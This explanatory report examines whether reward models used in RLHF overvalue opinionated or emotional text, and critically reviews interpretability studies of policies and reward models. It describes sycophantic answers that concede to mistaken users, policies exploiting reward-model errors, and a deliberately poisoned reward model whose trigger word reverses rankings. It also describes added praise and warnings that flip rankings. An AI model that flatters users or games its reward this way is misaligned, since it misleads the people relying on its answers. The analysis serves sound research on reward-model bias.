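# Do reward models overvalue opinionated and emotional text?

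## What is a reward model, and when does it overvalue opinion or emotion?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helps turn a language model trained to continue text into an assistant that answers questions. People cannot rate every answer produced during RLHF, so they compare a limited number. The reward model learns from their choices, and RLHF then uses its scores in place of human ratings.

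A reward model's score may depend on an answer's tone as well as its content. An emotional or opinionated answer may score higher than a plain one with the same content. The model overvalues emotion or opinion only if this difference in score is larger than people's own preference for the emotional or opinionated answer, so a test for overvaluing has to compare the two, both of which come from the way reward models learn.

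### From pairs of answers to a score

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers take a prompt, get two answers to it from a language model, and ask a person which is better. That person is often a crowdworker, who interprets written guidelines on matters such as helpfulness and honesty. The two answers and the person's choice form a preference pair. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this stage of training InstructGPT, the model whose training method became standard around the launch of ChatGPT.

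To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small linear layer to its final internal state. The score is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in that state. Training adjusts the weights, and the rest of the network with them, until the scores fit the human choices under the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

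P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If their scores differ by 0.5, it predicts that 62% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer. This rises to 73% for a gap of 1.0 and 88% for a gap of 2.0.

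For each pair, training tries to make this loss small:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1.0 higher than the rejected one, 0.47 if it scores 0.5 higher, and 0.97 if it scores 0.5 lower. Training therefore adjusts the network most for pairs that it ranks wrongly.

Only differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. To judge whether the model overvalues emotion, one therefore has to ask how much the score changes when the emotion in an answer changes and the rest stays the same, rather than whether a single score, such as 4 for an emotional answer, is too high.

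The other property is that the label covers the whole answer and doesn't record why a person chose it. If the chosen answers in a dataset tend to be warm, the network can lower its loss by raising the score for warmth, even if people chose those answers for their accuracy.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model and says they often fail in practice. Two of them are that a single number captures a preference and that it doesn't matter who labels the data. Suppose half the annotators choose the more enthusiastic answer 73% of the time and the other half choose it 27% of the time. The pooled rate is 50%, so the best-fitting score gap is zero, even though neither half is indifferent.

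Developers then use the reward model to train the policy, the language model that will talk to users. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is the average score minus a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can move from the starting model to raise its score. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Christian and colleagues point out that these methods capture equivalent preferences from the data, so skipping the reward model does not remove a bias toward certain tones from the labels.

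### Looking inside the network

A score alone does not show which properties of the text produced it, so researchers also study the network's internal activity. This activity is a long list of numbers at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). A feature is a direction in this activity that responds to a recognisable property of the text, such as legal language or anger.

Most individual numbers in the list respond to several unrelated things, so they seldom work as features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) considered a common explanation called superposition. Under this explanation, a network may store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

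A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a second, much simpler network that takes the internal activity x, computes a set of feature values z, and rebuilds an approximation x̂ as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by those values. In the basic version, its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values in z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each active feature, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. The dictionary can have more features than there are numbers in the activity it describes. Pythia-70M, a small language model that Cunningham and colleagues studied, has 512 numbers per token in its main internal stream, so a dictionary twice that size has 1,024 features.

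That is too many features to read by hand, so researchers have another language model interpret them first. They show it texts on which a feature is active and ask for a description. Then they ask a language model to predict from the description alone how active the feature will be on other texts, and they score the description by the correlation between predicted and actual values. The results are uneven. Cunningham and colleagues reported scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19 for the first five features in one of their dictionaries. The description with the negative score, "actions performed by a subject or object", sounds as plausible as the others but was useless for prediction.

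So a label such as "opinion" is a hypothesis about a feature, and its wording doesn't show how good the hypothesis is. This matters here because *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023), the most direct report of opinion and emotion features, relies on descriptions written by GPT-4. The paper examines a version of Pythia-70m trained to continue film reviews positively, not a reward model.

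Sparse autoencoders may also be the wrong tool for some tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review large evaluations in which simple classifiers, trained directly on a language model's internal activity, detected known concepts at least as well as sparse autoencoders did. They explain that an autoencoder's reconstruction of that activity cannot contain more information than the original, and usually contains less. In their view, sparse autoencoders are useful when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for. Sentiment is a known concept, so a simple classifier is probably better at detecting it, while a sparse autoencoder is more useful for finding what else affects a reward model's score.

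Descriptions cover only what activates a feature. To learn what a feature does, researchers use ablation, which means setting the feature to zero, letting the rest of the network run, and measuring the change in the output. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active mostly on apostrophes. Removing it reduced the prediction of "s" as the next token more than that of any other token, as one would expect if the network uses the feature to complete words like "let's". In a reward model, the relevant output is the score.

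### Five properties that are easy to confuse

"Opinionated and emotional" covers at least five properties of an answer. Suppose a user writes that working from home is better than working in an office and asks for a response. Each of these invented answers isolates one property as well as a short sentence can.

| Property | Answer | What the answer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | "Home workers often mention quiet mornings and pleasant lunches." | Strong feeling, or a verdict on the question |
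| Emotional intensity | "Some people adore it, and others are heartbroken to lose their colleagues!" | An overall lean towards positive or negative |
| Opinion | "The length of the commute matters more than the location of the desk." | Emotional wording, or a side in the user's comparison |
| Criticism | "That comparison is too crude, because it ignores the kind of job." | Strong feeling, or support for the user |
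| Agreement with the user | "Yes, that is correct." | Warmth, praise or reasons |

These properties always overlap somewhat. Criticism is a kind of opinion, and someone who agrees adopts the other person's judgement. But one property can occur without another, and research on classifying text offers real cases. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) notes that many writers treat sentiment and opinion as the same thing, but it also gives a narrower usage in which sentiment is only the positive, neutral or negative direction of an opinion. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) adds degree, meaning how far an emotion departs from its norm, which is what emotional intensity means here.

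Stance, which means being for or against something, is also separate from sentiment and emotion. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which has positive sentiment but a negative stance on Trump. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" takes a stance without emotional wording. In *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, Aldayel and Magdy (2019) built a dataset on four topics, checked their results on an established benchmark, and found that sentiment and stance do not match closely enough to use one as a measure of the other.

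Agreement differs from the other four properties because it depends on the prompt. "Open-plan offices ruin concentration" is negative and critical, and it agrees with the user in the example. The same words would disagree with a user who had just praised open-plan offices. A feature that responded only to the answer's wording could not distinguish these cases.

Test material often mixes these properties. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied several biases of reward models by rewriting answers. Its sample sycophantic rewrite, which answers a question about the health benefits of exercise, begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and goes on to call the benefits amazing and the question insightful. This combines agreement, praise, positive sentiment and high intensity, so if a rewrite like this scores higher, we can't tell which property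 was responsible.

### Four claims, and the gaps between them

The suspicion that reward models overvalue opinionated and emotional text combines four claims. Each claim can be made about any of the five properties, and it may be true of some properties but not others.

1. The reward model represents the property: its internal activity differs in a regular way between text with the property and text without it.
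2. The property changes the score.
3. The property changes the score by more than people's considered preferences warrant.
4. Training a policy against the score exploits the excess, so that the policy's answers show more of the property than people want.

Showing that a reward model represents a property requires a feature, or a simple classifier on the model's internal activity (a probe), that tracks the property on new texts. Reward models almost certainly represent sentiment, because they start out as language models, and tracking the tone of reviews, letters and arguments helps a language model predict the next word.

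This is also why we can learn so little about a reward model's score from what the model represents internally. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output is the sum of these units weighted by 0, 1 and 0. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. The first unit always holds i + j exactly, but setting it to zero leaves the output at 9 because its weight is 0. The final step of a reward model is also a weighted sum, and a direction that records tone may have almost no weight in it.

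Larger networks behave in the same way. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes controlled tests in which a probe recovered a property with high accuracy even though the network didn't need that property for its task. Probes can also mislead by picking up something that merely accompanies the property, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). For example, a supposed detector of emotion could be detecting exclamation marks.

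Showing that a property changes the score therefore requires an intervention. A correlation between emotional wording and high scores is not enough, since emotional answers may also be longer or more detailed. One kind of intervention changes the network's internal representation. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the representation and measures how the network's performance on its main task changes. With a reward model, the same method would compare scores before and after the removal. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) suppressed selected features inside several reward models and restored some of the rankings that small wording changes had reversed, so such features can decide which of two answers scores higher. The other kind of intervention changes the text. Researchers rewrite an answer in a different tone while keeping its content the same, then score both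 versions.

If such an experiment shows that warmth raises the score, that effect is not by itself an error, and neither is a negative effect of criticism. If someone writes that her father has died and asks how to word a notice to his employer, an answer that opens with condolences is better, and a reward model that ignored the difference would miss something people care about. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes empathy and supportiveness as desirable in general, and counts agreement as a failure only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

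A reward model overvalues opinion or emotion when it rewards them more than people do. Suppose people who see two versions of an answer choose the warmer one 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.20. If the reward model scores the warmer version 0.5 higher, it predicts a rate of 62% and overvalues warmth by 0.3.

Bharadwaj and colleagues turned this comparison into two measures, both based on human judgements of the same rewritten pairs. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the rewritten version scores higher. They argue that it should match the rate at which people prefer the rewritten version, not that it should be zero. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the majority of human judges disagree. Both measures are needed because the skew rates can match even when the model and the judges disagree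 on individual pairs. If people favour the rewritten version in 50 of 100 pairs, and the reward model favours it in the other 50, the skew rates match but the miscalibration rate is 100%.

Neither measure captures how much the score changes. A reward model that added 0.01 to every warm answer would have a skew rate of 100% on otherwise equal pairs, even though a gap of 0.01 implies only a 50.2% chance that the warm answer is preferred. To show convincingly that a reward model overvalues opinion or emotion, a study should report how much the score changes as well as how often.

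The word "considered" in the third claim raises a harder problem, because the labels may not record what people would want on reflection. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives several reasons, including that annotators rely on superficial features when hurried and tend to judge an answer with both strengths and weaknesses by whichever dimension stands out. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesizes that people more readily believe a statement when the writer sounds sure of it. If so, a reward model could match its labels exactly and still overvalue assertive opinions.

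A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from correct labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observe that when a dataset is full of valid user claims, each label may reward agreement for the right reason, yet the model may still learn to link agreement with reward in general. This overvaluation of agreement would show up only on claims that deserve correction, so the human benchmark has to include such claims.

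Even if a reward model is shown to overvalue opinion or emotion, training against it may not make a policy more opinionated or emotional. The policy may find easier ways to raise its score, such as writing longer answers, or the KL penalty may keep it close to its starting point. The bias may also appear in an experiment's rewritten answers but hardly ever in answers the policy would write. Testing for an effect requires training a policy against the reward model, or picking the highest-scoring of many sampled answers, and measuring opinion or emotion before and after. Because a policy can also pick up an effusive tone from other parts of its training, the best comparison is a second policy trained in the same way against a reward model from which researchers have removed the effect of tone.

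Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found evidence that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, other things being equal. But optimising against a model of such preferences does not necessarily increase every form of sycophancy. The preference model behind Claude 2, an assistant made by Anthropic, had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, the policy became more prone to repeat a user's mistakes without correcting them. That tendency fell when the researchers instead sampled many answers and kept the one that the same preference model scored highest.

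## What did the study that found opinion and emotion features examine?

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues first described their film-review policy in a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. The post presents the work as a study of "reward models learned during RLHF". This phrase refers to whatever the policy had learned about earning reward, but a reader could easily take the opinion and emotion features for features of a separate reward model.

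In a 2023 preprint, *Beyond Training Objectives*, Marks and colleagues used the term "implicit reward model". In the paper they published in 2024, they replaced it with "learned feedback pattern", meaning a pattern in a policy's internal activity that arises during RLHF and improves the policy's performance on the training task.

None of the published experiments looked inside a reward model. The policies got their training signal from four sources:

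| Training signal | Policies | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier of film reviews | Pythia-70m | GPT-4's descriptions of 50 features |
| A list of words with sentiment values | Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m, GPT-Neo-125m | Estimates of word values from internal activity, and reward after ablation |
| Preference pairs favouring helpful and harmless answers | The same three and Gemma-2b | Whether internal activity separates harmful from harmless text |
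| Preference pairs favouring toxic answers | The same four | The same |

The last two used direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model.

### From changed layers to described features

To find features, Marks and colleagues first measured how far each layer's weights had moved from the starting model during training. They chose the five layers that had moved furthest, expecting them to hold most of what the policy had learned from the reward. This excluded seven of the 12 layers in Pythia-160m but only one of the six in Pythia-70m.

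They then recorded each chosen layer's activity on film reviews and trained two sparse autoencoders on it. For Pythia-70m the dictionaries had 512 and 1,024 features. The features that an autoencoder finds depend partly on the size of its dictionary, so a feature that turns up in both is less likely to be an accident of one of them. To match features, the researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. They compared each feature d in one dictionary with every feature d′ in the other and took the best match:

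similarity(d) = the largest value of cos(d, d′)

They kept the ten features with the highest similarity in each layer, 50 in all.

Both autoencoders learned from the same film reviews, so a pattern peculiar to film reviews would appear in both and pass this check. The ranking also favours features that autoencoders recover reliably, which may not be the features that training changed.

GPT-4 wrote the feature descriptions. According to the preprint's pseudocode, the researchers ran only the first 50 tokens of each review through the policy. For each feature, they gave GPT-4 the five reviews that activated that feature most. The table of 50 descriptions omits the scores for how well each description predicts its feature's activity.

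The published paper reports a small human check of GPT-4's feature descriptions, using a similar Pythia-70m policy. Two of its authors each answered 40 questions. For each question, they read the five texts that most activated a feature and picked the best of four descriptions, or none. They chose GPT-4's description of that feature 67.5% and 70% of the time, against 25% by chance, so the descriptions carry some information. However, the three wrong options came from other features, so the annotators didn't have to choose between, say, "negative sentiment" and "negative sentiment in film reviews".

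### The opinion and emotion features

In the experiment behind these descriptions, the reward came from DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. The reward was the logit of the positive label, which is the classifier's raw score before it is converted to a probability, so text scored as more positive received a higher reward.

These are the descriptions closest to the properties this report is concerned with:

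| Layer | Part of GPT-4's description | Closest property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "negative sentiments or criticisms in the text" | Criticism |
| 3 | "disgust, surprise or extreme reactions" | Emotional intensity |
| 3 | "a positive critique of a film" | Positive opinion |
| 4 | "strong opinion or emotion towards movies or media content" | Opinion or emotional intensity |
| 4 | "statements of opinion or personal judgment about a movie or film" | Opinion |
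| 4 | "negative sentiment or criticism in the document" | Criticism |
| 5 | "critical or negative sentiment within the text" | Criticism |

None of the descriptions mentions agreement with the user, which is expected because the task has no user. Most of the descriptions outside the table concern film titles, people's names, the openings of sentences or broken-up words. Some of those in the table are also doubtful. For example, GPT-4 added that the extreme reactions in layer 3 often begin with "U" followed by disconnected letters, so that feature may respond to a fragment of a word such as "Ugh" rather than to disgust in general.

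The finding that bears on training is a comparison of counts. In the tuned policy, 21 of the 50 descriptions mention opinions or reviews of films. In the untuned model, Marks and colleagues counted 13 of 50. That is 42% against 26%, and a standard test for two proportions shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. The pooled rate is 34/100 = 0.34, so

z = (0.42 − 0.26) / √(0.34 × 0.66 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 1.7

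The p-value is about 0.09, meaning that if training had no effect on the rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −2 to +34 percentage points.

Even this calculation wrongly assumes that the features are independent random samples. Each group of ten comes from one layer, the researchers picked the features for similarity, and eight of the 21 are in layer 4. The study also examined only one tuned policy, so even a clear difference might not appear in a second training run.

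The counts are also imprecise. The paper counts descriptions that mention "opinions or reviews" in the tuned policy but descriptions "focused on sentiment" in the untuned model. If the researchers applied those criteria literally, the first is looser, since a feature for reviews in general would qualify. The paper lists descriptions only for the tuned policy, so readers cannot recount the untuned model's 13. Recounting the tuned policy's features takes some judgement, because only seven descriptions in layer 4 mention films together with opinions, reactions or reviews. The eighth must be a looser match, perhaps the criticism feature, whose description doesn't mention films.

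The researchers doubted that an ordinary language model would devote 13 of 50 sampled features to opinions on films, and they blamed the input. If every text is a film review, GPT-4 cannot distinguish a feature for negative sentiment from one for negative sentiment about films. Using opening passages may add to the problem, because reviewers often name the film and give a first verdict there. In the forum post, the researchers planned to use more varied text. They also considered training an autoencoder to turn one model's activity into the other's on the same input, which would give a dictionary of differences between the two models. That would address the effect of training more directly than counting descriptions does.

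### Rewarding words from a list

The other experiments with sentiment used a reward that anyone can compute by hand. VADER is a list of words that human annotators rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), with ten ratings averaged for each word. The reward for a text was

reward = (sum of the values of its words) / 5, limited to between −10 and +10

"Great" has a value of 3.1 and adds 0.62, while "bad" has a value of −2.5 and subtracts 0.5. The sum doesn't account for context, so "great" adds 0.62 even in "The film was anything but great."

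In the preprint, the researchers first used the same list to score GPT-4's descriptions, adding up the absolute values of the words in the descriptions for each model. The total rose after training in all three models they tried, from 58.1 to 90.9 for Pythia-70m, from 43.4 to 68.1 for Pythia-160m, and from 58.5 to 80.6 for Pythia-410m. But absolute values count "disgust" as much as an equally strong word of praise, and the measure depends on GPT-4's choice of words. The forum post calls it "fairly primitive".

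In the published paper, Marks and colleagues used probes instead. They took sentences from film reviews and swapped one word to make sets of three, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". For each set, they measured the distance between the policy's activity on the neutral word and its activity on the positive or negative word, and gave the distances for negative words a minus sign. They trained a linear regression to predict these signed distances from the autoencoder features, rescaled them to the range of the reward, and compared the predictions with the VADER values.

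The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the probe ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Policy | Kendall's τ | p-value | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
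| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |

Only the result for Pythia-160m is statistically significant, and it is small. Its τ of 0.093 means the probe ordered about 55% of word pairs correctly, ignoring ties, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that the policies may not have learned such fine distinctions from the reward. The probe for Pythia-160m did better on words the policy wrote more often.

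The sign accuracies look much stronger, but they are hard to reconcile with the correlations. If a list has equal numbers of positive and negative words, a probe that gets this many signs right should reach a τ of roughly 0.3 or more, even if it cannot rank words within each group. According to the paper, the probes' training data were highly imbalanced, which could explain part of the gap if the test words were imbalanced too.

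The probe may not measure emotional intensity well. In a printed sample of 30 words for GPT-Neo-125m, it scored the mild words "interesting" and "like" at 2.4 and 1.9, above the stronger "amazing" and "wonderful" at 1.3 and 0.9. VADER rates the strong words higher, at 2.8 and 2.7, compared with 1.7 and 1.5 for the mild ones. These few words are weak evidence, since they come from the policy with the weakest correlation, but they are consistent with a probe that separates praise from blame without separating strong praise from mild.

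A larger problem is that the researchers compared their trained probes with a regression with random weights rather than with the same kind of probe trained on the language model before RLHF. The trained probes could recover the signs from what the model had learned about tone before RLHF, so their success doesn't show that the policy learned anything about sentiment from the reward.

In the experiments on toxic text, Marks and colleagues used a language model to rewrite conversations in more and less harmful versions, then trained probes to classify the policies' activity on them. Accuracy was at least 99.9% in the policies trained to be helpful and harmless. It was at least 99.8% in the policies trained to prefer toxic answers, after the researchers swapped the labels so that toxic text counted as positive. The probes could therefore make the same distinction in policies with opposite training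 goals. Their accuracy shows that the policies' activity differs between harmful and harmless text, but the information about which kind earned reward came from the researchers' labels.

### Removing the features

Ablation comes closer to showing what the features do. Marks and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge from each description whether the feature was relevant to the training task, for example to "generate completions with positive sentiment". They set the relevant features to zero, had the policies write 1,000 completions to openings of 30 tokens, and measured the average VADER reward:

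| Policy | Reward before ablation | Reward after ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 2.07 | 1.96 | −5% |
| Pythia-160m | 1.95 | 1.69 | −13% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0% |

The result for Pythia-160m is the paper's best evidence that a policy used some of these features to write positive text. However, deleting any active part of a network can damage its output, and the features that GPT-4 picked were unusually active. On inputs that the probe for Pythia-160m rated strongly positive, they were active 19.7% of the time, against 4.1% for the average feature. To show that the features' meaning mattered, the researchers would have needed to compare this result with the effect of deleting an equal number of equally active features on other subjects. The paper also gives no margins of error and no average reward for the untuned models, so readers cannot tell what share of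 the gain from training the ablation removed.

The ablation also removed the chosen features together, so it does not show what each one does. This matters most for criticism. Criticism lowers reward in this task, so finding a feature for it does not mean that it is rewarded. The policy might use such a feature to detect a harsh opening and make the rest of the review kinder. It might also have kept the feature from its original training, where it helped predict how negative reviews continue. Marks and colleagues say in their limitations section that their method does not explain how the features affect the expected feedback.

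### From the policy to a reward model

The suspicion that reward models overvalue opinionated and emotional text rests on four claims. This study bears most on the first, that the network represents these properties, and makes it plausible for small policies trained on film reviews. It is reasonable to infer that reward models represent them too, since they also start as language models, but the study did not test this. Given the gap of 21 to 13, it is also unclear whether RLHF added such features or left them in place.

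Positive sentiment raises the score in these experiments because the researchers chose a classifier and a word list that reward it. This report is concerned with reward models trained on human choices, which could reward sentiment without anyone intending it. The experiments include no such model, and neither reward was designed to favour opinion as such or strong feeling, whether positive or negative.

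The experiments also lack a human benchmark for judging whether the reward is excessive. The VADER ratings do come from people, but those people rated how positive a word is, not how positive they would like a text to be. Without that benchmark, a policy that writes glowing reviews has done what the researchers trained it to do rather than exploited an error in its reward.

Researchers have to look for opinion and emotion features in the reward model itself to find out whether those features affect its score. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, *SAFER* (2025) and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* later looked for various kinds of features in reward models.

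## Which features raise or lower the score inside a reward model?

In a 2024 forum post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann searched a reward model for the features with the largest effect on its score. The reward model started as GPT-J, a language model with about 7 billion parameters that was already old at the time, and was trained on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset of about 160,000 preference pairs.

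The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each of six layers, with about 32,000 features per autoencoder. Features from the later layers were harder to interpret, and the autoencoder for layer 20 reconstructed the network's activity with large errors. The researchers suggest that activity in a reward model's later layers may not be a sum of a few features. This limits the method because the score comes from the final layer, and the autoencoders are least reliable near it.

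### Narrowing down 32,000 features

Ablating every feature on thousands of answers would take too long, so Riggs and Brinkmann narrowed the search in stages.

They ran the reward model on the dataset and kept the 2,000 pairs with the largest difference in score between the chosen and the rejected answer. On those pairs they estimated the effect of every feature by attribution patching, which uses the slope of the score r with respect to the feature's value z:

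change in r when the feature is removed ≈ −z × (slope of r with respect to z)

If a feature has a value of 2 and the score falls by 0.5 for each unit of it, removing the feature should raise the score by about 1.0. A single backward pass computes this rate of change for every feature, using the same calculation that training uses to adjust a network's weights.

The estimate is exact only if the slope is constant between the feature's actual activity and zero, so the researchers averaged the slope over four steps in that range to reduce the error. They then took the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, ablated them one at a time and recorded the real change in score. According to the post, ablating all 32,000 would have taken about 100 times as much computation. Finally, they wrote short answers with and without the text that seemed to activate a feature, and compared the scores.

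This procedure mainly finds large effects, because it uses only the 2,000 pairs with the most extreme gaps, little more than 1% of the dataset. A feature that adds a small amount to many answers, such as a mild bonus for warm wording, would seldom stand out among those pairs, so the search could easily have missed one.

### Courtesy, concession and admitted ignorance

These are the features that the post examines in detail:

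| Text that activates the features | Effect on the score | Result of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Raises it | Removing four features cancelled the gain for one wording of the answer and part of it for another |
| "You're right", "I stand corrected" | Raises it | Removing three features cancelled part of the gain |
| "I don't know" | Lowers it | Removing one feature raised one answer from 4.79 to 6.02 |
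| Text repeated from earlier in the conversation | Lowers it | Removing two features closed most of the gap |
| Web addresses | Lowers it | Removing the top five features did not close the gap |

The courtesy test used a correct answer, "France's capital is Paris." Adding "Thank you" raised its score, and adding "Thank you. No problem!" raised it much more. The main feature activates on "No problem" only when "Thank you" comes first. In these answers, the assistant both gives the thanks and accepts them. The post includes no human ratings, but people seem very unlikely to want this exchange added to a fact about France.

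Answers that told the user "you're right" and admitted to being wrong scored much higher on four factual questions, including who wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and how many planets the solar system has. Conceding to a mistaken user is a form of sycophancy, which is a different failing from a preference for tone.

Ablating the feature raised the score of "I don't know" by 1.23, which is enough under the Bradley-Terry model to turn an even choice into a 77% preference. The feature had been lowering the score of an answer that people chose. In a test where "I don't know" was the intended reply, it scored lower than an irrelevant statement about Paris and a joke about the user's mother, though part of that difference came from punctuation.

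None of these features responds to opinion or emotion as such. "No problem!" is polite and slightly positive, "You're right" expresses agreement, and "I don't know" admits ignorance, but none of them expresses criticism or strong feeling. According to the post, many other features looked like reasonable signs of a helpful answer, such as staying on topic and using correct grammar.

Riggs also found features for film titles and famous names, similar to those in the film-review version of Pythia. He couldn't use them to change scores with his own prompts, and he came to think they belonged to a group of features for items in a list.

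### Objections to the search

In the comments on the post, one reader called the features very superficial and asked whether sparse autoencoders can express only simple features, or whether preference learning really is this crude. Riggs blamed the reward model and its data, saying that GPT-J was a weak starting point, the dataset was inconsistent, and the finished model did not separate chosen from rejected answers well. He said he would be very surprised if the reward model behind ChatGPT had the same problems. That may be right, but he had no access to that model.

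Another commenter looked for the source of these penalties in the training data. The text "https://" appeared only in the chosen answer in 199 pairs and only in the rejected answer in 940. For "I don't know", the counts were 165 and 230. So both penalties have a basis in people's choices, but in many pairs people preferred the answer containing the penalized text.

These counts allow a rough comparison between the reward model and the people it learned from. If the presence of a phrase were the only thing a reward model could see, the score gap that best fits the choices would be the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts:

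- for "I don't know": ln(165/230) ≈ −0.33
- for "https://": ln(199/940) ≈ −1.55

Ablating the "I don't know" feature changed one answer's score by 1.23, nearly four times the 0.33 that the counts support. This is weak evidence that the reward model over-penalises "I don't know". The answer was among those the ablation affected most, so it is not typical. The counts also leave out everything else in the answers. If replies with "I don't know" tended to be better in other ways, a penalty larger than 0.33 could still fit the choices.

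The same commenter suggested that the test answers were too unusual to show much, since a reward model might rank ordinary answers sensibly and go wrong only on text unlike its training data. Riggs thought this probably explained the result for "Thank you. My pleasure". He believed that no answer in the dataset contained that variant, but he hadn't checked. His test prompts were also under 100 tokens long and included no multi-turn conversations. The objection applies less to the ablation that raised an answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02, since that answer came from the dataset.

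The most practical objection was that nobody had compared the method with a much simpler one. Developers already read high-scoring answers, notice that many are long or contain "thank you", and edit an answer to see whether the score changes. Riggs replied that features help to check such edits. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test the effect of length may also delete its final punctuation, and the feature values would reveal the second change. That is a sensible use, but the post leaves a comparison with simpler methods to future work, so it gives no evidence that the autoencoders found anything careful reading would have missed.

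### Adding praise and warnings

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* examines features closer to opinion and covers stronger reward models. The researchers started with pairs of answers that a reward model ranked correctly. They added a warning to the better answer, such as "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading", and praise to the worse one, such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users." They counted the pair as flipped if the worse answer then scored higher. One question was when the Declaration of Independence was signed. "August 2, 1776" scored higher than "July 4, 1776" until the researchers added the warning and the praise.

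They used 2,312 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, along with pairs built from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper's main results include only pairs that flipped, which could give the impression that the method always works. An appendix reports how often it did:

| Reward model | Harmlessness pairs ranked correctly at first | Share of these that flipped | TruthfulQA pairs ranked correctly at first | Share of these that flipped |
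|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 36.0% | 28.4% | 85.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 33.1% | 28.4% | 71.9% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 76.0% | 14.4% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 26.6% | 63.6% | 23.9% |

The two Skywork models are the most relevant because they had top results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Beaver-7B is an older model trained for safety. Poisoned-Reward-7B was trained on data that other researchers deliberately corrupted so that a trigger word would reverse the model's rankings.

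The dramatic TruthfulQA figures are hard to interpret because three of the four models ranked well under half of these pairs correctly at first, which is worse than guessing. Either the labels are poor or the models respond to another difference between the benchmark's own answers and the machine-written ones. The few pairs they ranked correctly may have had small score gaps that almost any change would reverse.

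The harmlessness pairs show a similar pattern. Across all four models, the more pairs a model ranked correctly at first, the fewer of them flipped. The share of flips may therefore depend on how firmly a model ranks the pairs as well as on how strongly it responds to praise and warnings.

The design also makes flips more likely. The researchers tried five combinations of praise and warning in order, stopping at the first that worked. For the Llama-based Skywork model, 36% of pairs flipped under at least one combination. The average rate for a single combination must be between 7.2%, if each of those pairs would flip under only one combination, and 36%, if each would flip under all five. The procedure is adequate for the paper's stated aim of showing that such flips exist.

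The experiment is less adequate for measuring how reward models respond to opinion. The researchers always added the praise and the warning together, so we can't tell which one changed the ranking. They report no test with neutral sentences, which would show how much any out-of-place addition affects the ranking. The praise and the warning also make claims about safety and reliability. "This response may be harmful" has a negative tone, but it also gives information that, if true, is relevant in a dataset about harmlessness. A reward model that lowers the score of such an answer may be responding to what the warning says rather than to its tone.

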